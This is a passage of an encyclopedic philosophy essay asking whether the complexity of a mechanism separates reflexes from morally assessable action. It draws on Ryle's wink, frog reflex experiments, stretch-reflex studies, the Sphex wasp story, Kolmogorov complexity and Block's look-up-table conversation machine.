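# Mechanistic complexity and the line between reflex and moral agency

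## The question and its terms

Nerves and muscles produce both an insult and the jerk of a knee under a doctor's hammer, but only the insult is usually someone's fault. Where the line between reflex and moral agency lies is a question for the philosophy of action and moral philosophy. One tempting answer is that simple mechanisms produce reflexes, while sufficiently complex ones produce conduct that people can call right or wrong.

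A boy's right eyelid closes and opens again. He could be twitching because the muscle has contracted by itself, blinking because someone has blown a puff of air at his eye, or winking to make fun of a friend who has just winked badly. The twitch and the mocking wink come from a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, which the anthropologist Geertz (1973) retells in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. The blink comes from *The psychology of volition*, where the neuroscientist Frith (2013) gives it as an example of a movement people cannot hold back. Suppose, as Ryle did for his boys, that the movements are identical and would look the same on camera.

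The camera misses several features of an ordinary conspiratorial wink, the kind the mocker is imitating. Geertz notes that such a wink is deliberate, is meant for someone in particular, carries a particular message, follows an established social code, and goes unnoticed by the rest of the company. He also passes on Ryle's point that closing an eye on purpose, where a public code makes that a signal, is winking, so the winker has not done two things where the twitcher did only one. The same goes for mockery, and the choice of description matters morally because people blame a boy for ridiculing his friend, not for contracting an eyelid.

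### Three questions about one movement

Whether the movement is an action, whether it is open to moral assessment, and whether the boy is to blame are separate questions, because in some cases their answers differ. All three answers are no for the twitch and the blink and yes for the malicious wink, which is probably why people so often treat the questions as one.

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley contrasts a squirrel that jumps off a tree with one that someone pushes off, and draws the same contrast between a wink and a twitch. Only the squirrel that jumps has done something, yet few people would call the jump right or wrong. So a movement can be an action without being open to moral assessment.

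If someone the boy had every reason to trust had falsely told him that his friend enjoyed this sort of teasing, the mocking wink would still be an action. We could still sensibly ask whether he ought to have done it, and the friend might say that he ought not. But the boy would have an excuse, and blaming him might be unfair. Judging what someone did is therefore different from judging the person, and this applies to good deeds too. In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly the case of a donor who does the right thing by giving to Oxfam but earns no moral credit because she gives only to cut her tax bill. Blame also doesn't always require an intention. Nailer's example is forgetting to keep a promise, which is hard to reconcile with the view that moral assessment attaches to movements, since the forgetful person may not have moved at all.

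Nailer lists six things "to blame" can mean, from mildest to harshest: judging someone to be bad, feeling indignant, giving a look of disdain, saying aloud that the person is bad, censuring them socially and punishing them. What justifies the mildest need not justify the harshest, so the winker might deserve a low opinion and nothing more. Philosophers draw a related distinction between attributability (the conduct expresses the agent's own evaluations or character) and accountability (others may fairly blame the agent, demand an answer or punish).

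### Behaviour, reflex, action

Biologists have no agreed definition of behaviour. *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* reports that Levitis and colleagues collected about 25 definitions from the biological literature alone. The founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, favoured a definition that *Structural analyses in the study of behavior* sums up as the reaction of a living being to external or internal causes, organised as a sequence of events in time. The words "living being" would rule out machine behaviour by definition, which seems the wrong way to settle whether machines can behave. A broader definition avoids this problem by counting as behaviour anything a system's body or output does, whether or not the system controls it, so all three eyelids behave.

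"Reflex" is a narrower term than "involuntary". A reflex is a fast response that a stimulus triggers through a relatively fixed pathway, without a decision. The blink at the puff of air is a reflex, but the twitch is only involuntary, because nothing outside set it off. Reflexes and actions can't be sorted by body part, since the same eyelid both blinks by reflex and winks. Frith contrasts the eyelid, which people can close at will but cannot keep open against the puff, with the pupil, which nobody can contract by thought alone or keep from contracting in bright light. How fixed the pathways are is a question for physiology.

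An action is behaviour that is the agent's own doing rather than something that merely happens to or in the agent. This definition leaves open what the difference consists in, and theories of action give competing accounts of it. An action does not have to involve visible movement. Kelley counts imagining a sunrise as an action, but not having the image of a sunrise pop into one's head.

Actions may well be common in nature. Frith argues that, for an outside observer, the key feature of a voluntary act is that it cannot be fully predicted from the preceding circumstances. By that measure many animals act voluntarily, including invertebrates. A cockroach that feels a movement of air runs away from that side, for example, but nobody can predict the exact angle it will take. Unpredictability may not be the right test, since a twitch is also hard to predict, and Frith himself thinks that a proper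 understanding of volition must include how acting feels from the inside. But if something close to his outside test is right, far more creatures act than anyone would blame for what they do.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Nailer's elder daughter used to ask him why she got into trouble for things her little sister got away with. He answered that her sister was just a baby, which he concedes satisfied neither of them. In technical terms, babies are not moral agents, but that answer is no better without a definition of moral agent.

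Under Tom Regan's demanding 1983 definition, which Nailer quotes, moral agents can use impartial moral principles to decide what they ought to do, and can then freely choose whether to do it. Nailer objects that people don't usually decide this way, and that groups as well as individuals might be moral agents. He keeps only the definition's general structure: moral agents have certain abilities, which make certain actions possible and certain responses appropriate. Which beings qualify depends on how those abilities, actions and responses are specified.

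On a moderate definition, a moral agent is a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong and to which they can address that judgement. The second condition rules out a river, because people can call its flood bad but cannot address that judgement to the river.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Nailer's younger daughter was a moral patient from the start, because neglecting her would have wronged her, even though her own kicks wronged nobody. Evidence that a creature can suffer bears on whether it is a moral patient, but does not show that anyone can hold it responsible for what it does.

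### What a mechanism is

Both the blink and the wink have mechanisms. Philosophers of science use the word more broadly than ordinary speech, where it suggests cogs. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one, and they warn against picturing only systems that push and pull. Their simplest case is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical state. The parts must be in the right places, with the cells close enough for the molecules to cross, and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right rate.

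Definitions multiplied after that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal one that many philosophers now share. A mechanism for a phenomenon, such as a behaviour, consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition drops the word "regular", so it covers mechanisms that work only once. That is useful for moral cases, since a person may compose an insult for a single occasion. The definition is also very broad. The entry's worked example is the greenhouse effect, whose parts include the sun and the atmosphere, so having a mechanism carries no moral weight by itself.

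The same entry records what it calls a consequential truism: every mechanism is a mechanism *of* something, and what belongs to it depends on what that something is. Comparing the complexity of two behaviours therefore requires first choosing a description of each. If the phenomenon is the eyelid's closing, the mechanism can be a few nerves and muscles, which may be much the same for a twitch and a wink. If the phenomenon is the boy's ridiculing his friend, the mechanism has to include whatever lets him remember the friend's attempt, know the code for winking and guess what will make the others laugh.

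### The threshold claim

The tempting answer can now take the form of an argument.

1. Mechanisms produce both reflexes and moral actions.
2. Those mechanisms differ in complexity.
3. That difference explains why only moral actions are open to moral assessment.

"Moral action" here means an action that is open to moral assessment, whether it is judged good or bad. The argument is meant to support the threshold claim, which is that behaviour becomes open to moral assessment once the mechanism producing it reaches some degree or kind of complexity.

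Only people who think something other than a mechanism produces moral action should object to premise 1, though it does stretch the analysis by Machamer and colleagues, which covered only molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether cognitive and social mechanisms fit too. Premise 2 is plausible, given the caution about descriptions. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, and the first two premises give it little support. For example, adults are heavier than infants, and people blame adults but not infants, yet no one thinks weight explains why.

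The word "once" also makes the claim stronger than it may sound. A defender of the threshold claim holds that a certain complexity is enough for moral agency. That complexity might only be necessary, in the way that a novel needs a certain number of pages but isn't a novel just because it has them.

Premise 1 also tends to raise the question of whether anyone acts freely if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. This is a separate question. People on both sides of it distinguish winks from twitches, and, as Nailer points out, a sceptic about free will need not deny that there are moral agents. Kelley mentions an exception, Helen Steward's view that every action exercises a power to do something or refrain, so that a deterministic world would seem to contain no actions.

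"Some degree or kind" covers two different claims. The first is that the line depends on amount, meaning how many parts, connections or steps lie between the stimulus and the movement. The second is that it depends on how the parts are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the underlying distinction between an aggregate, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of its parts, and an organised system, whose parts interact to do what none of them could do alone. If links are added to a chain from stimulus to response without changing its pattern, the first claim implies that the chain must become open to moral assessment at some length, while the second does not. Only the second claim allows that rearranging a fixed set of parts could be enough to cross the line.

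The anatomist J. Lockhart Clarke made an early, related claim in a two-part essay on the will, which began appearing in a medical journal in October 1862. The first part, *On the Nature of Volition, Psychologically and Physiologically Considered*, begins with the old dispute over the will and moral liberty. The second, *On the Nature of Volition*, concludes that no special faculty of will exists. Voluntary action, in Clarke's account, combines sensation or appetite, which prompts the action, with conscious intelligence, which regulates it, and the whole process is often "as completely reflex" as an involuntary one. When something hurts the foot, the centre that receives the sensation pulls the leg back. The same withdrawal may count as voluntary if it happens with the approval of the understanding, and through the intellect the pain can also cause a quite different action, such as moving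 the whole body away from the danger. This is nearer to the version about organisation, since the difference comes from a further component that regulates action and not from quantity alone. But Clarke was explaining what makes an act voluntary, which leaves the moral question open, and because his extra component is *conscious* intelligence, it is hard to tell whether the complexity or the consciousness makes the difference.

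The threshold claim has four main rivals, all compatible with premises 1 and 2. The first draws the line at intention: the wink is open to judgement because the boy meant to mock his friend, whereas he meant nothing by the twitch. The second draws it at reasons-responsiveness, the capacity of a mechanism to recognise reasons and to produce different behaviour when the reasons differ. For example, the boy would have stopped if he had seen that his friend was close to tears. The third draws it at phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, without which there would be nobody to blame. The fourth draws it at social practice, on the view that people become responsible by holding one another responsible. Frith comes close to this view when he calls responsibility a cultural phenomenon, unique to humans, that helps to hold groups together.

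## What reflexes and instincts turn out to be like

Reflexes and instincts (the unlearned routines of a species) have a reputation for being simple, rigid and purposeless that fits poorly with what physiologists and naturalists have found. For well over a century, they have tested it on frogs without brains, on human arms that a machine knocks off course, and on a wasp that became famous for its apparent stupidity. The threshold claim needs something to put at the low end of the scale, and reflexes look like the obvious candidate because of this reputation.

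### The frog and the acid

In a reflex arc, a sensory nerve carries a signal from a stimulus into the spinal cord or brain, and a motor nerve carries a signal out to the muscles, producing a reflex. The zoologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, credits Descartes with the idea. Descartes's example was that we can hardly help shutting our eyes when a friend thrusts a hand at them, even though we know he will not hurt us. Descartes concluded that the body's machinery shuts them without the soul's help.

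*The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) traces the fuller theory to two physiologists, Robert Whytt in the eighteenth century and Marshall Hall in the nineteenth. On their account, a stimulus sends signals through the spinal cord and back to the muscles without any involvement of the soul. Whytt still allowed a background role for what he called a "sentient principle". Hall was more of a mechanist, but he applied the account to only one of four kinds of muscular action and excluded voluntary movement.

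Experimenters traced the path of a reflex by cutting nerves at different points. Huxley describes these experiments in *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul*, a paper he read to a London debating society in 1870. Pinching a frog's foot makes the leg pull back, but not if the experimenter has cut the large nerve in the thigh. That nerve joins the spinal cord by two roots. Cutting only the hind root also abolishes the response. If only the front root is cut, the frog shows signs of great pain but does not move the leg, so signals must come in by the hind root and go out by the front one. Cutting the cord above both roots disconnects the foot from the brain, yet the leg still pulls back at once when the foot is pinched, while the front half of the frog takes no notice.

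Huxley thought "reflection" an incomplete description of how the spinal cord responds to a stimulus. The cord works more like a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour at the press of a button, than like a bell that rings when struck. A pinprick is a very simple stimulus, but the cord sends out a set of signals to different muscles, coordinated so that the foot moves away from the pin.

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment that made the spinal cord seem even more intelligent. Klein describes the procedure that later textbooks taught, which goes roughly as follows.

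1. Destroy the frog's brain, hang the frog from a hook, and touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
2. Note which foot it uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog in water and wait five minutes.
4. Amputate that foot and apply the acid to the thigh again.

The frog waves its stump, but typically it also tries to wipe with the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface. Hall had taken the wiping in step 2 as evidence that reflexes are mechanical. But the behavior after step 4 looks like choosing a new means to the same end, and Pflüger took it as a sign that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness. Huxley quotes him as holding that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, one that cries and scratches at the front and one that feels and wills at the back.

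The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system could have learned these movements before the operation, as complicated reflexes that could then run without any consciousness. On this view the movements seem purposive only because they are complex. But brainless frogs also solve problems they are most unlikely to have met before. If someone holds one of the frog's legs out at a right angle to the body and puts acid on it, the other leg gradually rises into the same odd position until it can rub the acid off. Huxley, who did not share Pflüger's conclusion, agreed that the cord could never have met this problem in ordinary frog life. Lotze could have said that what a frog learns is general enough to cover new cases, but that would be a large concession, because it means the cord contains something more flexible than a set of fixed responses.

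Other frogs did more. Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that when a frog of this kind swims up towards the surface and meets an upturned jar, it goes back down, gets clear of the rim and comes up again. Huxley describes one that climbs from the palm of a slowly turning hand to the back of it, placing its feet carefully. What a frog can do depends on how much of its brain the operation leaves, and early reports often omitted this. Huxley's frog had lost only the front part. A frog that keeps just the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, can still turn over when someone lays it on its back. Without the medulla, it stays on its back and stops breathing. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that even such a frog finds another way to wipe when it loses its preferred foot. The wiping frogs matter most here because they need only the spinal cord to do this.

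A simple rule, that irritation brings in more muscles the longer it lasts, might account for some of their apparent purpose. In Huxley's version of the experiment, the experimenter holds the preferred leg still, and the frog turns to the other one only "by and by". George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who became Pflüger's ablest ally, described a frog with only its medulla left that shut its eyelid at a light touch, raised a foreleg if the touching continued, and finally turned its head aside. The rule would explain much of this behavior. It would not so easily explain the leg that rises to match the other, because there the cord has to use the position of one limb to aim another.

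Lewes went much further. He came to hold that choosing a means to an end is the mark of sensation and volition, so anyone who finds such a choice in a brainless frog should credit the frog with both. He was confident that he could produce any visible sign of volition his opponents proposed in a frog without a brain. If they replied that no visible sign was enough, he argued, they lost their grounds for thinking that a healthy frog or a neighbour has volition.

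In one demonstration, Lewes used a frog with its brain intact and its spinal cord cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs along. When he put acid on the hind half, the hind legs tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Most observers would say that the hind legs had lost their voluntary power because they did not join in when the front legs crawled, but Lewes pointed out that by the same reasoning the front legs had lost theirs too.

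In his 1874 address, Huxley accepted the frogs' behaviour but reasoned from people to frogs. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet and cannot move his legs, but if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up vigorously. The movement is coordinated and obviously purposeful, though he is unaware of the tickling. If a man's severed cord is not conscious, Huxley argued, a frog's probably isn't either, so purposeful movement does not prove consciousness. He admitted that logic could not defeat someone who insisted that the severed cord has a private consciousness it cannot report, but he saw no reason to believe in one.

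Because the brainless frog hops and swims as well as a conscious one, Huxley saw no evidence that consciousness ever moves an animal's muscles. He thought it might accompany the working of the body as a steam-whistle accompanies the working of a locomotive, without affecting it. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. Huxley applied it to human beings too and called them "conscious automata", but he did not think this made them unfree. In his sense, a greyhound chasing a hare is free because nothing prevents it from doing what it wants, and it is unfree only on the leash. So a thorough mechanist could still distinguish free from unfree behaviour, and Huxley's distinction did not depend on how complicated the machinery was.

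Huxley's most striking human case is a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the skull, whom a Dr Mesnet studied. Every few weeks the man passed into a state lasting fifteen to thirty hours, in which he showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water. In one of these spells he began a letter to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet repeatedly pulled away the top sheet of paper, and each time the sergeant carried on writing on the sheet below, until he signed the fifth, which was otherwise blank. He then appeared to read the letter through and put in corrections at the right places on the empty page. Huxley thought the frog made it reasonable to suppose that the man was an unconscious machine during these spells, but conceded that nobody could prove it either way. If we hesitate to hold the sergeant responsible for what he wrote, it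 may be because we doubt he was conscious. It can hardly be because too little was going on inside him, since writing and correcting a letter is complicated by any standard.

More experiments would not have ended the argument, because both positions fitted every result. The psychologist William James remarked that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity". Klein points out that once physiologists reported exactly which parts they had destroyed, they soon agreed about what the frogs could do, but they disagreed about whether any behaviour is a reliable mark of conscious control. Those who accept purposive behaviour as a mark must count the brainless frog as conscious. Rejecting every such mark avoids that conclusion, but it leaves no better evidence that consciousness guides a healthy frog than a brainless one.

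On Klein's account, success elsewhere decided the matter. Physiologists who looked for a mechanical path from stimulus to response kept making discoveries, and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov and later the psychologist B. F. Skinner helped carry the approach into psychology, until researchers assumed the reflex arc and no longer tested it. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist W. B. Cannon could describe the frog experiment in a textbook and tell students that purposive movements need not be intended. He offered little support beyond a version of Lotze's old reply. Klein calls this a convention, not a discovery. That seems right about consciousness, because a research programme can succeed without showing that a frog's spinal cord feels nothing.

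James also described the mechanists' ambition in terms close to the threshold claim. If the spinal cord is "a machine with few reflexes", they could argue, the hemispheres of the brain may be a machine with many, and the number of reflexes may be the only difference. Even if that were right about behaviour, it would not explain why a machine with many reflexes should be open to blame when a machine with few is not.

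### The arm that a robot knocks

The doctor's hammer stretches a muscle, which then contracts. Physiologists study the same stretch reflex in the arm, where a robot can move the limb by a known amount while electrodes record the muscles' activity. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015) divides the muscles' response into periods, which the table lists in milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second).

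| Response | Time after the limb moves | Main route | Effect of trying to yield or resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-latency reflex | 20–45 ms | Spinal cord only | None |
| Long-latency reflex | About 50–100 ms | Spinal cord, brainstem and motor cortex | Persists when people yield, grows when they resist |
| Voluntary reaction | From about 100 ms | Widely spread through the brain | People can suppress it completely |

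A hammer tap strongly evokes the short-latency reflex and not the long-latency one, so the knee jerk belongs at the rigid end. The long-latency reflex is harder to classify. P. H. Hammond's 1956 note described how prior instruction influences an "apparently involuntary" muscle response, and later work supports the word "apparently". The long-latency reflex still occurs when people try to let the arm go, so they cannot simply switch it off, but it is larger when they try to resist. It begins about 50 ms before the earliest voluntary reaction, too soon for anyone to have felt the push and decided how to respond, so the intention must have changed the nervous system's settings in advance.

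The long-latency reflex also depends on the mechanics of the whole arm. Because the joints are linked, a robot can bend the shoulder by the same amount by pushing on either the shoulder or the elbow. Kurtzer and his co-workers did both while recording the activity of a muscle that extends the shoulder. The short-latency reflex was identical in the two conditions, as one would expect if it depends only on how far the muscle stretches. The long-latency reflex was larger when the force acted on the shoulder, where the muscle could best oppose it. The team then combined the forces so that only the elbow moved and the shoulder muscle did not stretch. The short-latency reflex disappeared, but the long-latency reflex still occurred, in the right direction to counter the force on the shoulder.

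Even the spinal response may be less rigid than the table suggests. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, asked how much time people need to prepare before their reflexes change. They tested 21 people and analysed data from 16. They didn't tell anyone to resist or let go. Each person held a robot's handle still against a light force until one of two targets lit up. Between 250 and 500 ms later, the robot jerked the hand 3.5 cm towards that target or away from it, and the person then finished the reach.

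The team compared a muscle's response to the same stretch when the coming reach would need the muscle to shorten and when it would need the muscle to lengthen. The stretch alone did not determine the response. In the later half of the long-latency period, all three shoulder and chest muscles responded more strongly when they were about to shorten, even with only 250 ms of preparation. The short-latency reflex showed the same pattern in two of the three, after 300 ms of preparation in a muscle at the back of the shoulder and after 350 ms in the main chest muscle, where the effect was significant only when the robot's steady force had taken the load off the muscle.

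This does not directly contradict Kurtzer, since preparing to reach somewhere is different from trying to resist harder. The sample was small, and the spinal effect was less consistent than the later ones. Rohlén and colleagues suspect that the nervous system adjusts the sensitivity of the stretch sensors inside the muscle beforehand, but they recorded only the muscles' electrical activity, not the sensors themselves. If they are right, the pathway can stay fixed while preparation changes the signal that enters it.

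The same three researchers (Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou, 2026) later reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, which had a similar set-up and 16 participants each, in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*. They estimated how much each feature of the task affected seven muscles at each stage of the reflex. From 25 to 50 ms after the jolt, the direction of the jolt and the load already on the muscle mattered most. From 50 to 75 ms, the direction of the jolt had the strongest influence, and the position of the target had begun to have an effect. The target had its greatest influence from 75 to 100 ms, still before voluntary reactions usually start.

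Its effect on the spinal response was small and appeared in only one of the two experiments. In the other, the jolt alone could carry the hand into the nearer targets, which may have left participants less to prepare for. The models also use averages across participants, so they don't show how much individuals differ.

Brain involvement does not provide a clean boundary either. Torell and colleagues cite experiments in which cats and monkeys still showed muscle activity in the long-latency period after surgeons had cut the spinal cord off from the brain. The long-latency reflex seems to combine the output of several circuits, some of them spinal.

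A reflex is still different from a voluntary reaction. The long-latency reflex involves no decision after the push, but it can depend on one made before the push, so describing it as "without a decision" can be misleading. Suppose two men are each steadying a ladder for someone else, one resolved to hold on whatever happens and the other to let go at the first jolt. Their arms will probably respond differently within a tenth of a second of the jolt, before either could react voluntarily. If the ladder falls, we will blame the second man for what he resolved to do, not for the size of his reflex at 70 ms.

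### The wasp at her burrow

The nesting routine of one wasp lasts far longer than a reflex, but it has become the standard example of behaviour that only looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. She does this however often he moves it, forty times on one occasion, and never pulls the cricket straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. Dennett used it to describe a fear about free will, that human beings may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

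In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found that details that complicated it had been dropped in retelling. Dennett and Hofstadter took it from a popular 1963 book about the brain by Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge had apparently taken it from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells and two co-authors. That book named the French naturalist Henri Fabre as the experimenter and reported in the same paragraph that two American naturalists had got a different result. Wooldridge left out both Fabre's name and the American result.

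Fabre's own account, published in 1879, reported mixed results. One wasp repeated the routine for forty trials, until he gave up, and others in her colony were just as stubborn. But at a second colony of the same species, the first wasp he tested went through the routine two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day he found a third colony whose wasps repeated the routine every time. He decided that the stubborn wasps were the norm and the others an exception. His counts did little to support that conclusion, but it suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts.

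The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham expected variation on Darwinian grounds, and they found it. They tested a wasp of another *Sphex* species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day she repeated her visit four times, but when they moved her prey a fifth time, she took it straight down. On the second day she did so after they had moved it four times. On the last day she ran inside seven times before dragging it in. Because they tested only one wasp, the result shows only that the loop can be broken and that this wasp did not get quicker at breaking it.

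Later zoologists used better methods and got results in between. In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Baerends reported up to twenty repetitions in a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, after which the wasp always gave up the extra visit. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959, but a second species in his study never went beyond three or four repetitions. He also noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that they can grip the prey from the right side. For them the visit is part of getting the caterpillar in, and they have to learn another way of turning before they can skip it.

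Jane Brockmann's 1985 test, on the Peckhams' species, was the most systematic. She moved the prey to fifteen different positions, between 2 and 8 cm from the entrance, in random order. Of her 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times and 10 broke the loop by pulling the prey in from one of the new positions. Another 5 gave up looking for the prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested 14 wasps, 4 stayed in the loop and 5 broke out of it. She thought even the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

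The story is partly true. Well over a third of the wasps in Brockmann's test never varied, and since the test stopped at fifteen, nobody knows how long they would have kept going. Breaking the loop also doesn't prove that a wasp has understood anything. The tendency to inspect might weaken with repetition, which would take very little intelligence. One of Teschner's wasps offers better evidence of a new solution. The wasp was working on a steep slope, and six times the caterpillar slipped away before she could turn and seize it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

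Baerends also found that a wasp can be rigid in one part of her routine and flexible in another. The species he studied looks after several nests at once. Each morning a wasp inspects her nests, and the number of caterpillars she then brings to each depends on what she found there. By changing the contents of artificial nests, Baerends showed that a single inspection could guide her provisioning for the rest of the day and even into the next. Someone who saw only her repeated visits to the burrow would think her behaviour much simpler than someone who saw only how she provisions her nests. Anyone who ranks creatures by the complexity of their mechanisms therefore has to specify which part of the behaviour they are ranking.

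Keijzer concludes that wasp behaviour is neither wholly fixed nor wholly variable, and that the Sphex story reveals more about the people who keep telling it than about wasps. He offers two explanations for its appeal. First, believers in an immaterial mind can use it to separate people from insects, while materialists can use it to suggest that people are machines too. Second, the story may exploit a quick, intuitive habit of sorting things into agents and non-agents. In one experiment he cites, moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Similarly, the wasp in the story seems to change from an agent into a mechanism when the experimenter takes control of her.

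Keijzer presents these as hypotheses, and it is a long step from moving shapes to wasps. But if the second hypothesis is even partly right, our sense that a creature is "just a mechanism" may come from seeing someone control it, and may be a poor guide to its internal complexity.

Behavior can appear purposeful without a brain, and people can easily overstate how rigid a behavior is. The threshold claim still holds, but it is harder to apply, because nobody can judge where a creature falls on the scale from how clever or stupid it looks in one situation. Most of these experiments also put an obstacle between the animal and the outcome without changing how much the animal wanted that outcome. Experimenters need to change how much the animal wants the outcome to tell goal-directed control from habit.

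## Which kind of complexity could matter

If the line between a reflex and an insult depends on how much complexity lies behind the behaviour, someone needs a way to measure the amount. Counting parts will not do, because a bin of loose wires has plenty of parts. The best-known general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s. It is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces something exactly. (Changing the programming language shifts the scores by no more than a fixed amount, so the choice matters little for large objects.)

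A string that repeats "01" half a million times is a million digits long, but a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses may have to contain the whole record. Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that are more than ten digits shorter than n, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

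Random noise has about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, which is a problem for using this measure to set a moral threshold. Suppose someone took a full description of a working brain and shuffled the connections at random. Producing the shuffled description would almost certainly take a longer program, because the original has regularities that a program can use. The shuffled brain would therefore be more complex by this measure, even though it could not do things a moral agent can do, such as insult someone.

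### The machine that looks everything up

Someone who thinks the amount of complexity matters could reply that noise does nothing, so only complexity that contributes to sensible behaviour should count. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Block, describes a machine with an enormous amount of this kind of complexity. The machine is designed to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Before the test, programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

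1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The list would be enormously long. Suppose people build conversations from 50,000 word-pieces (short words and fragments of longer ones) and an exchange runs to 100 pieces. There are then 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most of these are gibberish that the programmers can leave out. But Block counted only meaningful sentences and still arrived at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's talk, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge contributes half of the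 100 pieces and can type anything, that version still needs to cover about 10²³⁵ sequences.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun was clever. He compares it with a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, because he copies each one's moves against the other. We can't judge from these games how well Jones plays. Similarly, if the machine sent the judge a cruel insult, whoever wrote the line might be to blame, even without ever having met the judge, but it would make little sense to complain to the machine.

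Block infers from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, and still only one of them might be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour rule intelligence out, not that intelligence requires a mind built like ours. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, and then found that they processed information quite differently, he would still call them intelligent. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" his machine lacks.

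The machine's Kolmogorov complexity depends on how the programmers filled in its look-up table. If they made up each reply as they went along, no short program would reproduce their list, and its complexity would far exceed that of any brain. But Block also lets them work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say from a scientific theory of her. A program that simulates her and runs through every possible input would then generate the whole list, so the list's complexity would be little more than hers.

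Nobody could build such a thing. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. More speculatively, he suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would remove the limit on storage, or that a smaller table plus conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. But he concedes that tricks only delay the table's exponential growth, since the design is meant to substitute memory for intelligence. His reply is stronger against opponents who redefine intelligence as talking sensibly without an exponentially growing search. They have made intelligence depend partly on internal processing, which is what he wanted them to admit.

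The impossibility does matter to anyone who treats conversation as evidence rather than as a definition. A table of this size would not fit in the universe, so anything that can talk sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge says, must work in some other way. Good conversation is therefore a reason to infer some sort of organisation. But the impossibility doesn't save the threshold claim, because a machine with an astronomical amount of relevant complexity and no one to hold responsible is a problem for that claim whether or not anyone could build it.

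### Rules that change themselves

Alternatively, the arrangement of the parts could matter. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by how they transform their inputs, regardless of what the systems are made of. In their equations, I is the input at time t, R is the response and ε is random error.

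| Class | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system multiplies the input by a gain, α, which may drift but never depends on the input. It has no memory. |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed rule, T, transforms the input. The result can depend on an internal state that earlier inputs have left behind. |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | A further rule, G, changes the transformation in the light of the system's own response, so the next input meets a different T. |

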